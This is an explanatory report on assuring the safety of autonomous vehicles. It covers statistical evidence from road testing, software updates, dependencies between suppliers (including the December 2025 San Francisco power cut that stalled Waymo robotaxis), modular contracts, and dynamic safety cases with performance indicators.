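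In a simplified version, suppose the engineers are 90 per cent confident that the bus is at least ten times better than the target. The analyst assumes that it is exactly ten times better in that case, and that the other 10 per cent of the probability belongs to a bus only just worse than the target, which is the hardest kind to expose. After *x* kilometres without a collision:

> odds that the bus meets the target = (0.9 × e^(−*x*/10*d*)) ÷ (0.1 × e^(−*x*/*d*))

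The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95 per cent confidence, after 0.83*d*. But if the engineers start with 50 per cent confidence, they need 3.3*d*, which is longer than the rule of three requires. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) similarly finds a substantial advantage when the design gives strong reason to expect safety before road testing.

The shorter drive therefore depends on the 90 per cent figure, which has to come from the rest of the safety case. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning expert knowledge into such a number. If overconfident engineers set it too high, the calculation will overstate the system's safety, and the shorter drive will give them less chance to discover the mistake.

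Engineers can estimate collision rates from near misses using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates very rare events from the pattern of less rare ones. Hydrologists use it to estimate a thousand-year flood from decades of river levels. An engineer can record how close the bus comes to hitting something on each trip, fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to zero distance. According to Betschinske and colleagues, researchers who did this with recordings of ordinary driving got collision rates consistent with accident statistics, from much less driving than a conventional test needs. The estimates depended heavily on how they measured closeness.

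This assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a near miss. That is plausible for a bus that brakes slightly late, since it would do so many times before it hit anybody. It is a poor assumption for a detector that ignores people lying in the road, because the first sign of trouble could be a collision.

**Redundant design.** Werling and colleagues describe the method behind BMW's system for driving in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A standard correction for the small sample gives failure probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about

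> (1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3) ÷ 1,002² ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

A developer who tested the whole car as a black box would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

Nearly all of this gain comes from assuming independence. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, something about the scene causes two sensors to fail at once. The true failure probability is then about ten times higher than the estimate, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such scene. By the rule of three, the developer would need 300,000 encounters without a joint failure to show directly that such failures happen less than once in 100,000 encounters.

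BMW's engineers recognise that different sensors can fail for the same reason. For example, both radar and lidar can fail to separate stationary objects from the background. The engineers look for such shared causes in test-track experiments, include them in the risk model and train the sensors' networks on separate data. These steps make the estimate more credible, but its accuracy then depends on whether the engineers have thought of the important shared causes. Redundancy is sound engineering regardless of the statistics, but the factor of 100 is best read as an upper limit on how much it could reduce the operating experience needed.

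A computer can simulate a million encounters for the bus overnight. Betschinske and colleagues describe a way to estimate risk from scenarios. Engineers list the situations the vehicle will meet, estimate how often each occurs, simulate the vehicle's response and add up the expected collisions. They can also simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then correct for this by giving those results less weight. For example, if one in five simulated encounters is at dusk but only one in fifty real encounters is, each dusk collision counts as a tenth of a collision.

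Such an estimate is credible only if the list is nearly complete, the frequencies are right and the simulated sensors fail when real ones would. The last condition is especially hard to meet. Simulated camera images may show rain that looks realistic to a person but lacks the reflections that cause the network to make errors. Developers also usually simulate only some speeds and distances and assume that the system behaves similarly in between, which other researchers have shown is not always true.

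Developers can check a simulator by reproducing real drives in it, but they have many drives in ordinary traffic and very few that ended in fatal crashes. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, for which mileage provides little, but it covers only crashes that humans had, not new kinds that only a computer would cause.

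Betschinske and colleagues reviewed all of these methods and judged that none fully replaces road testing. Developers can combine the methods, but then every assumption behind them must hold.

### How much of the record survives an update?

The rule of three assumes that neither the vehicle nor its surroundings change while the vehicle accumulates distance, a condition that no developer of driving software meets. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability at City, University of London, defended the basic calculation in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, in December 2025. He argued that it gives the best possible case, so a claim that fails even when nothing changes must be overoptimistic. The calculation is less useful to a developer whose claim passes.

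Waymo counts the miles from all its software releases together. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's effect on crashes, but it doesn't establish that the next release is safe. Waymo says it decides that separately, through its safety case, before each release. Restarting the count from zero after every update would be too strict, because a minor change, such as correcting a spelling mistake on the passenger screen, doesn't make the earlier miles irrelevant.

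One way to find a position in between is to ask what has to be true for the old record to count. The new version is safe enough if the old one was and the update made nothing worse, so the old record supports a probability of at least

> P(old version met the target) × P(update made nothing worse, if the old version met the target)

Suppose the old version's record is long enough to make the first probability 99.9 per cent, and the engineers put the second at 98 per cent. The product is 97.9 per cent. Another billion miles with the old version could not raise it above 98 per cent, because those miles would not reduce the doubt about the update.

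Retraining a network can alter its behaviour in any situation, so engineers have to measure the change. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly. If every update carried an independent 2 per cent chance of making something worse, the chance that twenty in a row were all harmless would be 67 per cent. Testing or new driving could expose the harmful ones.

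Engineers can keep more of the old record by dividing it into two parts:

> rate of failures = how often a situation arises × chance that the system fails in it

The first part depends mostly on the road. If 200 people a year step in front of the bus, about as many will do so after a software update. The second part depends on the bus, so the engineers have to measure it again after the update. If they kept the sensor recordings, they can run the new software on all 200 encounters instead of waiting another year. Werling and colleagues store their test-track recordings for this purpose.

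A recording is a limited test because it does not change in response to the new software. If the new software would have braked earlier, the recorded pictures still show the view from a bus that braked late, and the recorded pedestrian cannot react to the earlier braking. The two parts are also not completely separate, because a bus that hesitates more may encourage more people to cross in front of it.

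Earlier operating data is even less useful as evidence when the sensors change. Data from BMW's existing customers can show which situations arise, but Werling and colleagues consider it insufficient for predicting how a system with newer sensors will perform in them, so they also need a development fleet with the new equipment. Even moving a camera can change what the software detects. Betschinske and colleagues found a 2021 press release in which a company claimed it could convert old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but they found no published details of the method.

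Driving after the update gradually shows whether common harms have become more frequent. Suppose a fleet covers 3 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. At the average rate for Waymo's cities, human drivers would have about 68 injury crashes in those 18 million miles, so a serious deterioration would soon be obvious. They would have only about 4 crashes with a serious injury or death. Even if the fleet had none, the rule of three would barely show that it had a lower rate than human drivers. For deaths alone, the developer would replace the software many times before it had enough miles to judge the first version.

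### Moving to a new city

When a system moves to a new city, its software stays the same, so its response to a familiar situation may carry over, but the situations it encounters and their frequencies change. Waymo's figures for separate cities provide a rough test of how well a safety record in one city predicts the record in another.

| Crashes with any reported injury, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
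|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in every city, but the size of the reduction varied. If the 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco had held in Los Angeles, the cars would have had 0.25 injury crashes per million miles there, or about 17 over the distance driven. The actual rate corresponds to about 58. Los Angeles is easier than San Francisco for human drivers, but it was not easier for the software. The figures pool several years and many software releases, so the differences may not all be due to the cities.

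Local evidence about rare harms takes time to build up. The company lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. At the human crash rate there, only about 1.9 serious crashes would be expected over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. In Austin, with 21.1 million miles and about 3.6 expected crashes, that chance is about 3 per cent. The Atlanta figure is persuasive only if the record from other cities is also treated as evidence about safety in Atlanta.

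Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose extending a new system's operation in steps, so that the risk at each step stays acceptable and the safe operation so far supports the next one. A simple calculation shows why the steps should be small. If an analyst starts with no knowledge of the collision rate and treats all rates as equally likely, then after *x* kilometres without a collision:

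> chance of another *m* kilometres without one = *x* ÷ (*x* + *m*)

After a million clean kilometres, a system has only a 50 per cent chance of completing another million cleanly, but a 91 per cent chance of completing another 100,000. Good evidence gathered before the first trip would improve both figures.

The same approach suits a software update. The airport has one bus, but a company with a thousand could update ten of them and watch for hard braking and minor bumps before updating the rest. If it updated all thousand overnight, they would cover the first 100,000 kilometres within a day, and any new fault would be in every bus.

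## What happens when systems depend on one another?

So far, the driverless bus has stayed on a private road under one operator. Suppose the airport extends the route across a public road to a railway station. The bus now has to cross at traffic lights, and it relies on four services that the airport does not own. The city transmits the state of the lights, a mapping company supplies the map, a mobile operator carries the data, and a contractor's remote assistance centre responds when the bus cannot decide what to do. SACE does not address the problems that arise when several systems work together, so the airport needs another way to argue that this arrangement is safe.

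### Hazards between the owners

| Link | What can go wrong | Why the owner's own safety case misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-signal data | A message arrives late, and the bus enters on a light that has turned red | The city's case is about the lights, which are working |
| Map | An update changes how the bus behaves on one stretch of road | The update makes the map better for most customers |
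| Mobile network | The bus loses its connection when a crowd fills the station | The operator does not know that a bus relies on the network |
| Remote assistance | Many vehicles ask for help at the same moment | The contractor has enough staff for an ordinary day |

A supplier can undermine a safety case without doing anything wrong. Suppose the airport's engineers programmed the bus to slow to 10 kilometres an hour wherever the map gives no speed limit. The mapping company later fills these gaps with the usual limit for each type of road, and the bus starts passing parked vans at 30. The company has no reason to warn the airport, because it doesn't know that anyone relies on the gaps.

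Services from different owners can also fail together, just as a car's sensors can. Suppose the signal data and the mobile network are each unavailable for one hour in every thousand. If they failed independently, the bus would lose both for one hour in a million. But if a power cut disables both for eight hours once every five years, the bus loses both for about 183 hours in a million, even though each supplier's figure is still correct.

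Responsibility is also unclear. The airport is accountable for its bus, but it cannot inspect the batteries that keep the mobile operator's masts running, and the operator never agreed to keep the bus safe.

### The Safer Complex Systems framework

*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) studies such problems for Engineering X, a programme set up by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation. It defines a complex system as one with emergent behaviour, which nobody could predict from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. A systemic failure is a failure of the whole system rather than of one component. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents were systemic because the danger arose from the aircraft and its pilots together, whereas a tyre that bursts because it was poorly made is a component failure.

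Some complex systems, such as aircraft, have a designer. Others are ad hoc, meaning they form as people connect things that were once separate. Examples include road traffic and the airport's arrangement with its four suppliers.

The framework has three layers. In a later talk, *Identifying and Addressing Challenges for Safe and Secure Complex Systems*, McDermid (2023) applied them to a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian.

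| Layer | What it covers | What failed in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Laws, regulators and standards | Nobody had regulated accountability for the safety of automated driving |
| Management | How organisations design, run and maintain systems, including their supply chains | Engineering processes were inadequate, and managers did not oversee the safety drivers properly |
| Task and technical | The equipment and the people who use it | The car did not correctly detect the pedestrian, and the safety driver did not notice |

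Engineers use the framework to trace causes and consequences across the layers, then look for controls. Some controls are part of the design, such as backup equipment, and others are part of how the system is operated. When a software fault disrupted British air traffic control in December 2014, operational controls kept flights safe. Staff had rehearsed for emergencies, they limited the flow of traffic, and experienced engineers had immediate access to the system.

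McDermid gives the example of smart motorways, some of which use the hard shoulder as a traffic lane. After a successful trial on the M42, the authorities built more of these roads under different conditions, without adequate refuges or equipment for detecting stopped vehicles. People died in collisions with vehicles that had stopped in a live lane. One of the causes he lists is that nobody systematically analysed how the changes affected the safety case.

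The study's boldest claim is that growing complexity is "outstripping our engineering methods". McDermid and colleagues support it with case studies, a workshop and a questionnaire. These are good sources of examples, but they do not measure whether complexity is growing faster than engineers' ability to manage it. The study also found that accident rates had fallen steadily in some industries. In 2023, McDermid described the framework as "largely descriptive" and said it had been used only a few times, mainly after the event. The framework is a helpful reminder to look beyond the equipment, but engineers cannot yet use it to work out how to design a safer connection between systems.

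### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

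| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo that is in the way |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own sites have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
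| 17:43 | A dispatcher phones Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times, and after more than 96 per cent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the typical crossing went well.

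Other people bore most of the consequences. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, while calls from the public were 40 per cent above average. Stopped cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven of the 42 incidents the city identified. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand, but SFMTA counts at least four such incidents and thinks its own records miss many more. The city's account describes delays but no injuries.

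Waymo blamed a backlog of confirmation requests in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The requests came from a procedure that it had adopted as a precaution when its service was new and was now adapting to its larger fleet. The mobile network may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut disabled mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource attributed some delays to local connectivity. Waymo's later filing attributes the slow answers only to the number of requests, so it remains uncertain how much the network contributed.

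### Could anyone have predicted it?

A sensible precaution can bring a fleet to a halt. Suppose a company has 60 buses and two remote assistants, who each take a minute to handle a request. On a normal day, each bus requires help once every two hours. That makes 30 requests an hour, and the assistants can handle 120, so buses rarely wait long.

During a power cut, each bus needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The assistants can still answer only two requests a minute, which is enough to keep about 20 buses moving. The other 40 stand in the road, and each waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

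No component has failed in this example. An engineer could correctly write in a safety case for a single bus, based on a year of records, that an assistant usually answers within seconds. The hazard appears only when someone considers all the buses together. Burton and McDermid argue that traditional analyses, which trace the effects of component faults, are no longer sufficient for such systems. A fault tree that began with a broken part would miss this problem.

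Yet the calculation needs only arithmetic. Waymo told the regulator that the power cut presented a "novel challenge", but Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. Dispatchers had also struggled to get an effective response from the hotline six months earlier, in June 2025. The overload was therefore hardly emergent by the strict definition. Engineers had a suitable method, but it seems nobody had both the duty and the information to apply it to the whole fleet and the streets around it. The event supports the study's emphasis on management and governance better than its claim about engineering methods.

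The city still doesn't know where each long stop happened or how long it lasted, because Waymo chose to disclose the total number but treats the detailed records as confidential. Emergency planners could use those records to find out whether cars tend to stop near fire stations.

Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's software treats every car as independent.

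Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help, and can now tell its cars when an area has lost power so that they send fewer. These are sensible remedies for another power cut, but other events can also stall the fleet. On 4 July 2026, several cars ran out of battery in holiday traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). In November, flooded streets stopped several more (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo also recalled its software that month, partly because of trouble at junctions where people direct traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*), as police had needed to do during the power cut.

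### Contracts between the parts

When a system depends on other organisations, engineers can write a modular safety case, divided into parts with stated interfaces so that they can change one part without rewriting the rest. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, explain why they adopted this approach at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and other technology. They first tried to write a single safety case for the navigation of an autonomous ferry, but it needed too many claims with too many connections, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to share all their details with each other.

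They used contracts, an idea from software engineering, to divide the argument. As in the contract for the person detector, each part guarantees something as long as its assumptions hold. That guarantee then supports an assumption of another part. On the ferry, one component guarantees predictions of where nearby obstacles will be, and the component that plans the ferry's movements assumes that it receives them. Engineers can examine each contract separately by asking whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption were true. They also examine each connection by asking whether one part's guarantee could be true while the assumption it supports was false. The safety case has one module for every contract and one for every connection.

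For the airport's crossing, the contract might be:

The guarantee is that the bus does not pass the stop line while its light is red. It depends on three assumptions: (1) each message from the city matches what the lights show when the city sends it, (2) each message is at most half a second old when the bus receives it, and (3) the lights show amber for at least three seconds before red.

The bus approaches at 30 kilometres an hour, covers about 25 metres in three seconds, and needs 16 metres to stop. If the amber signal takes half a second to reach the bus, the bus travels about 4 metres before it does. The guarantee still holds, because the bus can stop if it was more than about 20 metres from the line when the light changed, and otherwise it passes the line before the light turns red.

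Now suppose the mobile operator reroutes its data, and messages take two seconds to arrive at busy times. The bus travels almost 17 metres before it receives the amber signal, so it can stop in time only if it was at least 33 metres from the line when the light changed. If it was between 25 and 33 metres away, it can neither stop in time nor reach the line before red.

The city kept its promise to send every message promptly and correctly. The bus's software works as its engineers intended, and the mobile operator never promised a maximum delay. The failure arose because the city's guarantee covers messages only as they leave its equipment, while the bus's second assumption is about messages as they arrive.

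McGeorge and Glomsrud describe two ways to close such a gap. The supplier can improve its part, for instance if the mobile operator sells the airport a guaranteed maximum delay, or the customer can assume less. For example, the city could stamp each message with the time, and the bus could slow down whenever the latest message was more than half a second old. This would add the assumption that the clocks of the city and the bus agree.

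A written contract also makes it easier to trace the effects of a change. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on agreements between AI agents, gives the example of a payment provider that changes its access policy. An engineer can follow the argument from that policy to every contract that relies on it. But somebody has to learn of the change first. In the bus example, engineers would see longer delays in the time stamps even if the mobile operator didn't announce a change.

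Contracts do not reveal an assumption that nobody thought to write down. In the 60-bus example, each bus's contract might assume that an assistant answers within 30 seconds. Engineers need another contract, for the whole fleet, to discover that this cannot be true for all the buses at once. The fleet contract would limit the number of requests or guarantee enough staff. McGeorge and Glomsrud would extend contracts to the city's transport system and its emergency services, with robotaxis guaranteeing to stay out of emergency lanes. Their paper reports practical experience and does not compare its results with another method's.

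### Certificates that machines check

The airport can negotiate with four suppliers, but other machines are used together in combinations that nobody can list in advance. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) gives the example of a baler, which a tractor pulls to gather hay and which can control the tractor's speed and steering. Farmers combine tractors and balers from many manufacturers. At the time, the products on sale worked only in particular pairs that the manufacturers had analysed together.

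Their alternative is a conditional safety certificate. As with an ordinary certificate, safety experts check the argument for one machine and issue the certificate before sale, but they leave some conditions open. A condition can be a demand on another machine, such as sufficiently reliable speed control, or a fact that the certified machine can check in use, such as its location. The certificate lists several levels of guarantee, with the conditions for each.

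When the farmer connects the machines, they compare certificates automatically. The check starts with machines that depend on no others and works up to the baler, which then offers the best level whose conditions are all met. One danger is that the tractor might start moving by itself while somebody stands beside it. Near houses, where bystanders are more common, full automation requires a more reliable safeguard against this than in a remote field. If the tractor's guarantee is good enough only for remote fields, the baler can use its full functions only there. At the lowest level, the baler may not steer the tractor or start it from a standstill.

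The bus could have a certificate of this kind for the crossing:

| Conditions that the bus checks | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Recent signal messages, a working network and an available assistant | Cross at up to 30 km/h when the light is green |
| A working network and an available assistant, but no recent signal messages | Stop at the line and ask for confirmation |
| None of these | Stay on the airport's side and turn back at the last lay-by |

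In a power cut, the bus would fall to the lowest level and never reach the junction, provided it checked the conditions before passing the lay-by. The lowest level must not depend on any outside service. Similarly, Nick Tudor argues in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025) that a drone must be able to decide what to do when communications fail, because a controller on the ground can then do little.

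Schneider and colleagues acknowledged that their certificates were not mature enough. An industry would first have to agree on a common language for guarantees, and engineers would have to show that the automatic checks are themselves reliable. A machine may also be unable to tell for certain whether a condition holds. In *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, Adler lists a related technique as promising but says it is still unclear how to certify that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough.

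### When somebody wants the bus to fail

The first assumption in the crossing contract was that the city's messages match the lights. Suppose the city's records show one wrong message in ten million. A random error would seldom coincide with a lorry on the crossing. But someone who can forge messages can send a false green light to every bus at once, whenever a lorry is coming. The one-in-ten-million figure measures only equipment faults, not the risk of forgery.

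Backup systems lose some of their value when failures can be deliberate. A second mobile network helps if the two networks rarely fail together by chance, but an attacker may choose to jam both. Millions of kilometres of safe driving are also poor evidence that a vehicle would withstand an attack, since attackers may not have tried yet.

An engineer arguing that the bus is safe therefore also has to argue that it is secure. McDermid recommends treating security breaches as possible causes of hazards, and analysing safety and security together from early in the design. At the crossing, the city could digitally sign each message so that the bus can reject forgeries, and the time stamp would expose an old message that somebody had recorded and resent. The bus could also compare the message with what its camera sees. If an attacker jams the signal, the bus falls to a lower level of its certificate.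 This fallback also needs analysis, because an attacker who can stop every driverless vehicle in a city can use them to block ambulances.

A record without known breaches is limited evidence that a system is secure. One of McDermid's slides contains an illustrative argument that a university's examination database is adequately secure, meaning that students will succeed in attacking it no more than once in ten years. The argument cites the database's defences and eight years without unauthorised access. Even if successful attacks happened at a constant random rate, the rule of three would rule out only a rate worse than about one every 2.7 years. But the rate can change suddenly if a student finds a weakness and tells others about it, and the university may have missed a successful attack. The argument therefore has to rely mainly on the evidence about the defences.

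According to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), regulators and standards bodies have begun to demand a systematic approach to security, and companies in safety-critical industries are exploring security cases modelled on their safety cases. The literature reviewed in the paper contains little on how to check the quality of a security case.

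### How much do engineers reuse?

Modular safety cases could save work, since a company could write the argument for a component once and use it in many products. It could also reuse patterns, which are argument templates with blanks for the details. The incentive to reuse arguments is strong. Schneider and colleagues mention that car companies may have to assure more than a thousand variants of a powertrain control system in a year.

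There is little published evidence of how often this happens. In the ferry project, for example, engineers relied on existing assurance for the complicated system that holds the vessel in position and concentrated on the new navigation software. McGeorge and Glomsrud say, without giving figures, that in their experience modules are easier to reuse when engineers build them around the responsibilities of the different companies. The tractor manufacturers' reliance on particular pairs suggests that reuse was limited in that industry in 2015, but it is not evidence about other industries or later years.

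York's argument patterns are public, and researchers have applied patterns of this kind to examples such as the automated parking system. These examples show that a pattern can fit a new case, but not that using it saved a company time or that the reused argument was sound. A module about brakes that assumes level ground is dangerous on a ramp, however many products have already used it. We could only find out whether reuse works if companies published how many modules they carried over unchanged to another product, and how often they later discovered that an assumption no longer held.

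## How can a safety case keep up with a system that keeps changing?

An assumption that was true when an engineer wrote it down can stop being true in four ways.

| What changes | Example from the airport | How the operator might find out |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The developers release a new version of the person detector | They announce it |
| Its surroundings | A hotel opens by the service road, and more people walk there after dark | Somebody counts pedestrians |
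| How people use it | Regular passengers learn that the bus always stops, and step out in front of it | Somebody watches recordings |
| What is known | A supplier discovers that its speed sensor gives wrong readings in heavy rain | The supplier sends a notice, or there is an accident |

Only the first kind of change is reliably announced, and even that depends on who made it, as with the mapping company that filled in missing speed limits.

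Changes in use are particularly easy to miss. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument assumes that drivers react to it. But a driver who hears it more often than necessary may start cancelling it without thinking. The argument then no longer holds, even though the train and its buzzer have not changed.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, discuss "practical drift", in which people gradually use up a system's safety margins through small compromises that seem harmless. Suppose the airport's staff let the bus run in light snow because passengers are waiting, although its safety case forbids this. Nothing goes wrong, so they do it again, and each uneventful trip makes the rule seem less necessary, until running in snow becomes normal. Denney and Pai compare this to driving at the speed of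 the surrounding traffic when everybody is over the limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier.

### Tracing a software update

Change-impact analysis identifies which parts of a safety case a change affects. Kelly and McDermid divide it into a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, engineers recognise the change, mark the part of the argument it touches, and follow the links from there. In the recovery phase, they decide on a remedy and repair the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards. The remedy may damage something else, so they may have to repeat the process.

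Suppose the bus's developers retrain the detector to recognise people in wheelchairs. The new network is better at this but larger, and the bus now takes 0.9 seconds to respond instead of half a second. The engineers follow the links from the detector:

| Part of the safety case | Effect of the update | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recall test | The results describe the old network | Repeat the test |
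| Stopping on the open road at 30 km/h | The bus needs 19.5 metres instead of 16, and can see 25 | The claim holds, with less margin |
| Stopping beside a parked van at 20 km/h | The bus needs 10.3 metres instead of 8.1, and can see 10 | The claim fails |
| Brake test | The brakes still need 12 metres from 30 km/h | No change |
| Door interlock | It does not use the detector | No change |

The update has therefore made the bus unsafe beside a parked van, even though it improved the detector. Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the operator can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. The simplest remedy here is to restrict the context. The operator could lower the speed limit beside parked vehicles to 18 kilometres an hour, at which the bus needs just under 9 metres to stop.

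Kelly and McDermid want engineers to record a reason whenever they decide that part of the safety case needs no change, because a wrong decision ends the search for other affected parts too early. They found software essential for all but trivially simple arguments, but they left these decisions to the engineer.

On the open road, the spare distance kept the change from affecting the top claim. Engineers can plan for such a margin. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a nuclear reactor's protection system has to respond within five seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and tests measure 2.4. The engineers later learn that the analysis tool had a flaw. They have to redo the analysis, but the tests still support the claim with more than two seconds to spare. A corrected figure of 2.9 seconds would change one line of the argument but not the claim above it.

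### The link that nobody drew

The bus also has a monitor meant to stop it when the camera lens is dirty. Suppose the monitor relies on the detector's confidence scores, which used to fall when the picture was blurred. The new network gives high scores even to blurred pictures, so the monitor now identifies a dirty lens 20 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent. Using the earlier figures for the lens and the detector, the bus now handles 1.3 per cent of encounters unsafely, up from 0.9 per cent.

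The engineers miss this because the safety case lists the monitor's test report as evidence but doesn't link it to the detector. Each of their decisions was reasonable, and the record of the analysis looks complete.

Kelly and McDermid acknowledge this limit. A GSN diagram shows how evidence supports claims but not how one piece of evidence depends on another, so they recommend recording those dependencies in a separate model. Researchers have since tried to automate more of the search. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Ankit, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to identify the parts of a safety case that a change affects, and Wagner and Carlan want software to do this whenever a change occurs. Automation makes the search faster and more consistent, but a program that follows only recorded links will miss the lens monitor, as the engineers did.

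The best protection is to repeat some tests that the analysis marks as unnecessary. Smearing the lens and driving at a dummy would take an hour per release. A surprising result would expose a link that the analysis had missed.

### Dynamic safety cases

Change-impact analysis starts once somebody knows about a change. To find changes sooner, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, 2015) proposed dynamic safety cases, which are linked to operating data and revised by engineers as the data, system or surroundings change. Engineers repeatedly identify the greatest uncertainties in the argument, monitor them in service, analyse the data to update their confidence in the claims, and respond by changing the system or the argument.

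Denney and Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, later applied this to an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the danger is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. Several barriers are meant to prevent this, including emergency braking and one that disengages the network when its estimates can't be trusted.

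In their invented figures, the first barrier failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 75 per cent. They set an indicator of no more than two failures in ten taxi operations at dusk, in poor visibility on a wet runway. Then the operator, wanting to move aircraft off the runway sooner, lets the network stay engaged for longer, and the barrier fails four times in ten. Denney and Pai combine the old and new results:

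> reliability = (successes in tests + successes in service) ÷ (all tests + all uses in service) = (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

They also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, from 5 to 6.7 per cent. Together these changes raise the estimated chance of running off the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, about one and a half times the approved level. The event stays in the same official risk category, so a safety manager looking only at categories would miss the increase. If the operator then delays the emergency braking, the estimate rises to 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved level. All of this could happen without an accident.

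This calculation shows the operator how much more likely an accident has become. *CUBICS* points out that monitoring systems typically report only whether somebody or something has crossed a limit, which leaves the operator to work out the increase in risk.

However, the example uses very little data. Even if the barrier were exactly as reliable as in the tests, it would have a 47 per cent chance of failing more than twice in ten operations, and a 22 per cent chance of failing at least four times. An operator who acted on every breach would often be responding to chance. Denney and Pai chose the numbers to illustrate the method, and a real operator would need a longer period or a looser threshold.

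*Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a talk by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), sets out what to do with the results. If the risk has risen but is still within the target, the operator can improve the weak barrier or accept the risk. If it exceeds the target, the operator should stop. If accidents become more frequent even though every known cause and barrier performs as predicted, they conclude that the design is incomplete, since something outside the analysis must be causing the accidents. For the airport, that would be a reason to look for a new hazard before adjusting any numbers.

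### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires this kind of monitoring. Companies that follow it attach safety performance indicators to claims in the safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and a breach means the claim may be false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish indicators from evidence, although both may use the same data. Engineers generally gather evidence before an assessment to support a claim, but they use an indicator to find out when the claim has stopped being true.

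The bus might have this one:

| Part | For the bus |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bus recognises people at least 20 metres away |
| Measurement | People whom the laser scanner registers as an object at 25 metres, but whom the camera network recognises only within 20 |
| Threshold | More than 10 in every 1,000 people the bus passes |
| Action on breach | Limit the bus to 18 km/h that day and review the recordings. If nobody finds the cause within a week, bring back the driver |

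The laser scanner is needed because the bus cannot count people it fails to detect. Herd and Heinemann avoided this difficulty by testing their indicator in a simulator, where the true position of every traffic cone is known. They record a violation when the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in one image. After every ten images they update their confidence in the claim about the detector. A set without violations raises it slightly, and violations reduce it immediately. They depart from ordinary Bayesian updating so that their confidence responds promptly to violations.

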